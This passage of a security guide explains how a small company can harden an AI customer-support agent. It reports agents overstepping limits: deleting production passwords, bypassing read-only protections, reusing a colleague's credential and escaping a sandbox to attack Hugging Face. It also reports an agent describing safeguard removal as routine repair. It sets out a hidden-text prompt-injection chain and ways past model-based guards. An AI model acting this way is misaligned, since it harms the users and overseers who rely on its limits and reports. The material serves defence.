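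The computer that runs the change program connects to both networks, so it should accept the network agent's proposals and forward no other traffic. If the company can't maintain that program, it should give the network agent read-only access and have the IT staff enter changes. Entering changes by hand would take little extra work for a company that changes its firewall rules a few times a month.

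## How do these defences fail, and how is a failure caught and contained?

The mail-order company's defences depend on rules and programs that two IT staff set up and maintain. A mistake in a rule or program may go unnoticed for months, because a failed control doesn't interrupt anyone's work. An organisation can look for such mistakes with a penetration test, in which it authorises people to attack its systems.

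### Two penetration tests

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM ran in 2025. Both targets were proprietary agent products, which are usually reviewed more strictly than open-source projects.

One product helped developers fix bugs on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report problems. When a project's owner put a special label on a bug report, the agent read the report, searched the code and proposed a fix. The testers found that anyone who could file a report could attack the agent:

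1. The attacker files a report with instructions hidden in an empty link. The web page shows blank space, but the agent reads the underlying text.
2. The owner sees an ordinary bug report and labels it. The developers had treated this label as consent to anything the agent did next.
3. The agent runs the attacker's commands. Its command tool accepted only listed commands, but some of those could start other programs.
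4. The agent's container connects to the attacker's server and gives the attacker direct control. From there, the testers could reach stored copies of other projects that used the product.

A limit on outbound connections would have stopped the attack at step 4, but not a quieter attack in which a false error message led the agent to propose a harmful fix.

The other product let customers build their own chatbots and run Python code. The model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page let customers run code without involving the model. The containers had no limits on outbound network traffic. Files remained in storage between sessions, so one customer might have found another's.

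The testers learned that the developers had relied for protection on cloud infrastructure that already hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring didn't flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

Tests of two products can't show how common these flaws are. The testers also had the GitHub product's code, though they believe a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. The same kind of hidden text could affect the mail-order company, whose reviewer reads customers' emails in the ticketing system. If that system shows formatted emails, the reviewer may not see text that the agent reads. Showing the reviewer plain text would fix this.

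### Four recurring failures

NVIDIA's red team found much the same problems in the agents it assessed over six months. The table lists the four recurring failures next to IBM's results, with a check that the mail-order company could do in an afternoon.

| Failure | NVIDIA's red team | IBM's tests | Check for the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people can use the agent | Any authorised user of the internal network could instruct agents that held individual employees' credentials | Anyone who could file a bug report could influence the agent | Try to edit one of its tickets from an account in another department |
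| Tools run arbitrary code | Asking for a script was sometimes enough to take control | Both products | List the harness's tools and confirm that none runs commands |
| No outbound limits | Testers could connect directly to the agent's environment | Both products | Try to open an outside website from the agent's machine |
| Secrets in plain text | Tokens in files, command histories and program settings | Certificates and internal addresses on the chatbot platform | Search the agent's machine for passwords |

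Many developers had relied on instructions to the model, or on a second model that judged requests. NVIDIA's testers got past these defences by claiming to be administrators, or by working up to a forbidden request in small steps. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. The support agent can't ignore strangers, so its other controls have to be stronger. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it assessed or how many had each flaw.

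### Out-of-scope actions on harmless tasks

Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios around ordinary requests, each with something nearby that the agent should leave alone. In one, a user asks for a folder to be tidied. Two of its five files are rubbish, and another is the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents shown deleted the passwords.

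Over about 7,500 runs, the share with an out-of-scope action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. These are the results for three models, each tested in four harnesses:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing. But in a follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), OpenHands had the highest rate of all, 57.2%, when running a different model, GLM-5. *SNARE* found out-of-scope actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. Its software searched for the scenarios in which each agent failed most, so that figure isn't a rate for ordinary work. Both studies suggest that the harness matters at least as much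 as the model, but neither gives a ranking that a buyer could rely on.

Stating an agent's limits in the request reduced overstepping, though by an uncertain amount. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't say what the agent could touch, and in none when it did. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

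Newer models don't reliably obey written limits either. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Each of the three models tested got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. After the researchers added a written rule against bypassing it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

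The pressure to cross a limit is greatest when an agent can't finish its task within the limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks of this kind. In one, set in a helpdesk much like the mail-order company's, the agent had to check whether an ordinary account could read a restricted ticket, but it was not allowed to change who owned any ticket. The only way to read the ticket was to reassign it. Across all the tasks, the models crossed a stated limit in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. The researchers call these rates an upper bound, since most real tasks can be finished legitimately.

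More capable models didn't necessarily misbehave more. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the unrestricted tasks than Sonnet 4.6 and also kept to the limits far more often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

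None of these studies gives a base rate for a support agent, but they are a good reason for the company to remove the agent account's permission to reassign tickets. This is more dependable than telling the agent not to reassign them.

### What a capable agent can do inside a network

An attacker who gets into the company's network can now use an AI agent too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures how well agents can attack simulated company networks. According to The Decoder, one of these networks has about 20 machines in four segments, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

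AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the network, in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026, and that it averaged 22 steps. By May it had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The network was deliberately vulnerable, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

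AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route to compromise. Security specialists reviewed the design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The agents started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take control of its research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time it was used.

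GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that speed, an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 10 a.m. on Saturday, and the mail-order company's IT staff would not return until Monday.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to incidents. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to put behind other machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade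 a capable security team. That caveat doesn't cover the mail-order company, which is not hardened and has no security team.

The safeguards may also matter less over time, because attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On 70 separate cyber tasks, the best of these matched closed models from four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder, although they were further behind on the simulated networks. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' capabilities.

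There is less evidence from real networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a live university network, where an agent called ARTEMIS compared well with human professionals at a fraction of the cost. The sample was small, and the IT staff knew about the test. They noticed some of the suspicious activity but approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show how far the agent would have got if they had intervened.

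### Environments that were not isolated

AI laboratories have had their own isolation failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Caldwell and colleagues use a similar escape, in which an agent looks for the answers to its test, as an example of crossing an unstated boundary.

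OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox without an internet connection was isolated, but the agents got out through the internal package service. Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its model training for two weeks, according to Axios. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

The laboratories have also reported smaller cases, which Lim and Neo summarise. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running, and it copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the job. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 ran a blocked command by calling it under another name. In both cases, the agent found a route that a restriction didn't cover. AISI's misconfigured router shows that specialists make such mistakes too, even in a network they built for security testing.

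The mail-order company can test its assumption by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine by every route it can list, including the ticketing system and the backup storage. It should repeat the test whenever someone adds a service that the agent can use.

### Working out which agent did it

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a leading laboratory needs days to identify its own agents as the likely source of an attack, a small company with poor records may never do so.

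Suppose the mail-order company adds a billing agent and, to save effort, runs it on the support agent's machine with the same ticketing account. The staff then find that 60 tickets were changed at 2.14 a.m. Both agents appear under the same address in the firewall log and the same account in the ticketing log, so the staff can't tell which one made the changes. They have to suspend both agents and search the records of both.

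If each agent had its own machine and account, staff could use the logs to narrow the search to one agent. To find the cause, they would also need to know which task that agent was working on. If the harness, the lookup program and the ticketing system all record the ticket number, staff can search for 9071 and follow that task from the customer's email to the draft. The machines' clocks must agree, or the events will appear in the wrong order.

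Separate accounts help only if agents can't use other people's. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's is accessible. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, though in some sessions they never found it. When DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted code this way, the record named the colleague, who had done nothing. After the user objected, the agent used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission.

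An agent's description of its own work can mislead an investigator even if every statement in it is true. When GPT-5.6 Terra removed the protection from a read-only file, it described each step as a routine repair of permissions. Lim and Neo point out that someone reading the log would see a file being fixed and might not realise that the agent had removed a safeguard. The record of an agent's actions should therefore come from the programs that carried them out. The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping because they may show which text influenced it, but Eykholt and colleagues found that the products they tested didn't always log these reasons.

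Logs must also be out of the agent's reach, because an attacker who controls the agent could delete evidence or add false entries. At the mail-order company, the firewall, lookup program and ticketing system should send each log entry to a separate log server as soon as it is created. These systems should be able to add entries but not change old ones, and no agent should have an account on the server. The server should also raise an alert if any of the systems stops sending entries during working hours, since an attacker might be blocking them.

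### Two harmful actions in 20,000

Good logs are useful only if somebody reads them. Suppose the agents' machines record 20,000 actions a day, which is 100 for each of 200 customer emails once file reads and connections count. Two of the actions are harmful. The company buys a detector that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- Correct alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day
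- False alerts: 19,998 × 0.01 = about 200 a day

That makes about 202 alerts, of which 0.9% are real. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 17 hours a day. The two IT staff work 16 hours a day between them and have other jobs to do.

The detector looks accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alerts. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

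*share of alerts that are real = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)*

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the result. Reducing false alerts changes it a great deal:

| Catches | Wrongly flags | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 202 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| 99% | 1% | 202 | 1% | 17 hours |
| 95% | 0.1% | 22 | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| 50% | 0.01% | 3 | 33% | 15 minutes |

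The detector in the last row misses half of the harmful actions but may be the best choice for this company. If the staff can spare an hour a day, they can check only 12 of the 202 alerts in the first row. If they chose those 12 at random, they would find a harmful action about once every nine days. With the last detector, they would find one a day on average and have 45 minutes of the hour left.

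A small company can get close to the last row with fixed rules that flag events that should never happen in normal work. The support agent's machine needs only a few connections, so any attempt the firewall blocks is worth checking. The lookup program can send an alert when one ticket leads to requests for several customers' orders. Staff can also add a fake order that belongs to no customer, because an agent that asks for it is probably searching where it shouldn't.

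Such rules won't detect a misleading reply about the right order, because it breaks none of them. The employee who reviews the drafts has to catch it. An alert at 2 a.m. is also little use if nobody sees it until nine, so the lookup program should respond to the most serious events itself by refusing all further requests from the agent until someone investigates.

### Containing the support agent

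Suppose that at 3.10 p.m. the lookup program refuses 40 requests from one ticket, each for a different customer's order. The staff don't yet know whether an attacker controls the agent's machine or the agent is following an instruction in an email. They can take the same steps in either case:

1. **Stop new credentials.** Someone tells the token service to issue nothing more to the support agent. If they began by revoking the old credentials, the harness could request replacements within seconds.
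2. **Revoke the old ones.** These include the agent's mail and ticketing passwords and its key for the model provider. An attacker may have copied them to another machine, where they would still work after the agent's own machine went offline. Staff should also end any open sessions, because changing a password doesn't always log out someone who is already connected.
3. **Cut the network.** Someone disconnects the virtual machine's network card from the server that hosts it, where an attacker inside the virtual machine can't reconnect it.
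4. **Preserve the machine.** The staff pause the virtual machine and save its memory and disk where no agent can reach them. Shutting it down would erase the memory, which may contain the conversation and any program the attacker was running.
5. **Undo the effects.** The staff use the logs to find every draft and ticket the agent changed, and then reverse the harmful changes. Doing this earlier would be wasted effort, because the agent could make the same changes again.

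Unplugging the machine first, as many people would, is right if staff can see data leaving, because it takes seconds. In other cases, it leaves a stolen mail password usable from the accounts laptop, and staff may wrongly believe they have contained the attack. With a prepared script, the first three steps should take a minute or two, so the order matters less.

A company without a token service would instead set the lookup program to refuse the agent. If the company has a token service, the lookup program should check each credential against a list of revoked ones. Otherwise a stolen credential would work until it expired, though each one lasts at most ten minutes and covers only one customer's orders.

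Step 4 conflicts with the company's precaution of starting a clean virtual machine for every ticket, because the server may delete the evidence on the old machine before anyone sees the alert. The server should keep any machine whose ticket has triggered an alert. The saved copy will contain customers' details and possibly working passwords, so few people should have access to it.

### Recovery

The company can't undo a disclosure, so it has to find out whose details got out. If the lookup program's log shows that it refused 40 requests and allowed three, the staff have at most three customers to contact about that ticket. Without a trustworthy log, they might have to assume that all 50,000 customers were affected.

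Deleted data is recoverable only if the backup survives. Qu and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which a coding agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored on the same volume. No account that an agent uses should be able to change or delete backups. Restoring the ticketing system from last night's backup would also erase a day of legitimate work, so reversing the agent's changes one at a time is usually better.

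Before restarting the agent, the staff need to remove the email that caused the trouble, along with any ticket that quotes it. Otherwise the agent would read the same instruction again, even on a clean virtual machine with new passwords. They can then check their fix by sending a copy of the email to a test agent that can see only invented orders.

Until then, employees have to answer the emails. At five minutes each, 200 emails a day take nearly 17 hours of staff time, so the company should decide in advance who will answer them and which can wait. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh recommends practising incident response and being able to isolate compromised systems while critical services keep running. On a quiet afternoon, the two IT staff could each practise containing the working support agent once alone, because one of them will sometimes be on holiday.

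## What should an organisation with few resources do first?

The mail-order company has budgeted 20 days of staff time for hardening, far less than it would need to follow all the published advice. Government agencies and AI companies recommend many of the same controls but differ on how much an agent should do by itself.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The most cautious advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies. NSA (2026), the announcement by the US National Security Agency, gives the release date as 30 April. The guidance sorts the risks into five groups, which the mail-order company might meet as follows:

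| Risk group | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | The support agent's account can also issue refunds |
| Design and configuration | Someone chooses weak settings or adds an unchecked component | A new tool comes with access to every mailbox |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | The agent closes difficult tickets to shorten the queue |
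| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | A billing agent accepts the support agent's mistake as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused the harm | Two agents share an account, and a customer gets two refunds |

The agencies want organisations to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to deploy them in phases, giving them more access and autonomy as evidence accumulates and less after failures. An appendix lists prerequisites, including least privilege, credentials that expire when the job ends, a sandbox and a tested incident plan. In the same appendix, the agencies tell owners to include only components they fully understand, but nobody fully understands a language model.

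The recommended practices follow an agent's life cycle, from design and development to deployment and operation. The last two stages matter most to the mail-order company. They contain about 60 practices, which would take 30 days at half a day each. The agencies don't rank them by how much work they take. Limiting an account's permissions might take an afternoon, while setting up cryptographic attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running unmodified code, could keep two IT staff busy for weeks.

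The agencies also suggest looking for simpler alternatives to an agent. If the company added a parcel-tracking page to its website and that halved the 140 daily emails about orders, the agent would have 70 fewer to read a day.

### Company guides and unfinished standards

OpenAI gives security chiefs a checklist of seven actions: list the agents, rank them by potential harm, set conditions for expansion, limit each agent's authority to its task, test the safeguards, review changes and prepare to intervene. It recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

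Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a guide with three tiers of controls. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access-control software, says the lowest tier is enough only for small teams. Even that tier requires identities that are hard to forge, and short-lived tokens instead of fixed keys and shared passwords. The support agent would not meet these requirements, because it logs in to the mail server with a fixed password. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay by a long-time writer on zero trust, calls the guide's controls competent but describes the guide as a commercial because it names no authors or sources.

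NIST's overlays for AI agents aren't ready. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists overlays for single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases. Since August 2025, the project has produced a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. It was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

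NIST has made more progress on identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, minimal, temporary access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't meet all ten principles.

All these publishers want identifiable agents with limited, revocable access and good records. They disagree more about autonomy. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusing employees' requests to connect agents drives them to do it secretly, without records and usually without an off switch. He would accept risks that an organisation can limit and monitor.

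| Publisher | Interest | Position on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Protect governments and critical infrastructure; gain little if a shop answers email faster | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
| OpenAI | Sells models and agents | Expand as evidence grows, with independent checks on consequential actions |
| Anthropic | Sells models, agents and a security product | Accept risks that the organisation can limit and monitor |
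| NIST | Writes standards; its agent identity project aims to speed up adoption | No general limit; stronger controls for riskier uses |

The two companies' advice leads to much the same design for the support agent. OpenAI calls for a check before an agent contacts customers, and Clinton recommends that an agent which reads untrusted content should only draft external emails. The agencies' advice would rule the support agent out, but the organisation could follow that advice for every new task and have a director approve the support agent in writing as an exception.

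### A plan for two IT staff

The hours below are assumptions for staff who know the network but haven't secured an agent before. They add up to 160, or 20 days. If two employees each spend one day a week on the plan, it will take ten weeks.

| Step | Hours | Threat it reduces | Depends on | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the agents and write a one-page emergency stop | 12 | Agents that nobody knows about or can switch off | Nothing | The employee who didn't write the page can follow it |
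| 2. Remove stored passwords and unneeded tools | 20 | Stolen credentials and harmful commands | Step 1 | Old passwords fail, and a new search finds none |
| 3. Limit outbound traffic | 20 | Theft of data through direct connections | Step 1 and two weeks of traffic records | Outside addresses and name lookups fail, but a test ticket works |
| 4. Separate the agent's virtual machine | 36 | Lateral movement and damage to payroll | Traffic records and a tested payroll backup | The agent's machine can't contact payroll, and the accounts laptop can't contact the agent's machine |
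| 5. Limit credentials to one customer's orders | 40 | Emails that ask for other people's orders | Authenticated sender addresses | A test customer can't get another customer's order |
| 6. Protect the logs | 20 | Lost or altered evidence | Separate accounts and step 5 | The agent's account can't delete an entry, and staff can trace a test ticket |
| 7. Practise a full shutdown | 12 | Slow or incomplete containment | Steps 5 and 6 | Each employee can do it alone, and the old credentials fail afterwards |

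Staff should first list the organisation's AI agents, because they can't safely change a password until they know what uses it. To find agents, they should check the firewall log for connections to model providers, company card statements for AI subscriptions, and the mail system for outside apps with access to it. Agents hosted elsewhere may not appear in the firewall log. For each agent, staff should record its purpose, its owner, the systems it can reach and the actions it can take. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Ben Beath of the consultancy Avanade says no agent should go live without a named person to contact if it breaks.

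**Staff should next remove stored passwords from the agent's machine.** A stolen password may work from any of the company's 400 devices, even if the agent's machine is restricted. The database password has to stay there until step 5, but its account should be able to read only order and delivery details. Staff should also turn off the agent's automatic emails, command tool and permission to reassign tickets, which takes an hour or two. *Zero Trust for AI Agents* (Valenzuela, 2026), a checklist for the training company SANS, also starts with an inventory and least privilege.

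Outbound limits come before the other network changes because the office firewall can enforce them immediately. Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker then has nowhere to send stolen data. This slightly overstates the protection, since data could still leave in a reply to a customer. The server must also block traffic with false addresses from the virtual machine.

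The virtual machine already exists, so most of the work in step 4 is moving payroll to a second one and putting the agent in its own network segment. Staff should do this just after a payday, to leave time to fix any problems before the next one. They should also turn on the orders server's host firewall so that the accounts laptop can't contact the database directly.

**Scoped credentials (step 5) could reasonably come earlier.** Pomerium reports that Anthropic's guide puts identity first and treats network segmentation as a backstop. Step 5 is the only step that stops a malicious email from getting the agent to read other customers' orders. It comes fifth because it needs the most work and some programming, and because an employee checks every draft in the meantime. A company with a programmer on staff should do it third.

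**Protected logs come next** because the lookup program from step 5 produces the most useful entries. Staff also need to decide how long to keep them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police went unnoticed for 72 days. Keeping a year of logs is affordable because, at 20,000 entries a day and an assumed 500 bytes each, they would take up less than 4 GB.

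**The full shutdown drill is last** because it tests the credentials and logs from the previous two steps. Until then, staff can use the emergency page from step 1, even if it only explains how to disconnect the virtual machine. Before restarting the agent, staff should repeat the checks for steps 3 and 6. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports similar advice for AI laboratories, which is to confirm that logging, outbound limits and shutdown all work before restarting an agent.

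After the first ten weeks, the company has budgeted 12 days (96 hours) a year for upkeep. Updating the clean copy of the agent's machine takes an hour a week, and repeating all the checks takes a day each quarter, which leaves 12 hours for drills and repairs. The budget doesn't cover handling alerts, which would take another 55 hours a year at 15 minutes per working day.

### Existing tools, free software and purchases

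The first three steps take 52 hours and require no new equipment. The company already has the office firewall, virtual machine software, the firewalls built into its servers, and the account settings in its mail and ticketing systems. Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner, quoted by IT Brew, says organisations can build a sandbox from segmentation and firewall rules without buying a dedicated product.

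Some free software takes staff time to maintain. If the office firewall has no proxy, Squid can filter outbound connections by name, and rsyslog can send log entries to another machine. Both need security updates, and someone has to notice if they stop working. The lookup program also needs an owner, because a change to the database could break it. NVIDIA announced an open-source safety platform for agents in September 2026, but a company with one support agent can finish the simpler work before considering it.

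The $3,000 internal firewall is the most useful purchase, but it can wait if the server and the office firewall each have a spare port for a dedicated cable. An old computer can store the logs until the company buys the $2,000 storage. A dedicated server, a token service, a commercial monitoring system and a second network can wait until the company has more agents or gives one a riskier task.

### Tasks to refuse until conditions are met

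Finishing the plan doesn't make every task suitable for an agent. The company should refuse these until it meets the conditions:

| Task | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Sending replies without review | The address comes from the order record, fixed rules check which customer's data a reply contains, and reviewers have found no serious errors in 12,000 drafts |
| Searching orders by surname | An employee has confirmed the customer's identity, and the search returns only that customer's orders |
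| Changing delivery addresses or issuing refunds | An employee approves each change, and the order or payment system enforces a limit |
| Running commands or installing software | The agent uses a disposable machine with no passwords and no connection to the orders server |
| Changing firewall or switch settings | A separate program tests each proposal, and an employee approves it |
| Deleting logs or backups | None; no agent gets this permission |

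The figure of 12,000 comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* independent drafts, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

*3 ÷ n*

Suppose the company could tolerate one serious error a month, such as a reply containing another customer's address. It handles about 4,000 emails a month, so it needs an error rate below 1 in 4,000. Checking this would take 12,000 drafts without a serious error, or 60 working days at 200 drafts a day.

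The count means little if tired reviewers miss errors, so a supervisor should occasionally plant a bad draft to see whether they catch it. The count also doesn't measure the risk of deliberate attacks, so fixed rules are a separate condition.

The company should restart the count when it changes the model. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helped staff respond to incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic upgraded the agent's model and changed none of its tools, permissions or instructions. While waiting for an employee to arrive, the agent found the cause of a fault and asked another agent to write a fix, which it had never done before. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production. OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but it doesn't mention a new model, which should also prompt a review.

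The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* sets criteria for each increase in an agent's autonomy, and the company also needs criteria for reducing it. A single reply that discloses another customer's data should be enough to bring back human review of every reply.

### Would such a limited agent still be useful?

Even an agent that can't send an email or change an order could save more time than the 160 hours the IT staff spent on the plan. Checking a day's drafts takes just over three hours, compared with nearly 17 for answering the emails by hand. If a quarter of the drafts were useless and employees had to write those replies themselves, the total would rise to 7.5 hours. That would still save about nine hours a day, so the support team would save more than 160 hours in 18 working days.

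The objection is stronger for tasks where an agent is useful mainly because it acts without supervision. An agent that proposes refunds saves little time if an employee has to investigate each one from the beginning. The company should leave such tasks to employees or use ordinary software with fixed rules.

### Does partial hardening give false confidence?

A half-finished plan could be dangerous if a manager hears that the agent is now "secure" and lets it send replies. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, an essay about personal and coding agents, warns that an agent can be authenticated, sandboxed and still dangerous. After step 4, the support agent would be authenticated and sandboxed, but it could still read any customer's order.

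The IT staff can reduce this danger by giving the director a one-page list of the remaining risks. Even after step 7, the agent could write a misleading reply, customer records would still go to the model provider, and nobody would be watching for alerts at night. Even when all seven steps are complete, the director should decide whether to expand the agent's use based on the conditions for each task.

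*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* repeats a useful test from Anthropic's guide, which is whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. A firewall rule that removes a connection passes this test if the firewall works, but a filter for suspicious phrases only makes an attack tedious. The essay suggests that tedium may still have some value, because attackers also have to pay for their models. But a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost only $168, so the expense would probably deter few attackers.

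Partial hardening is better than running the agent with none, but if the company can't find 52 hours for the first three steps, it should switch the agent off.
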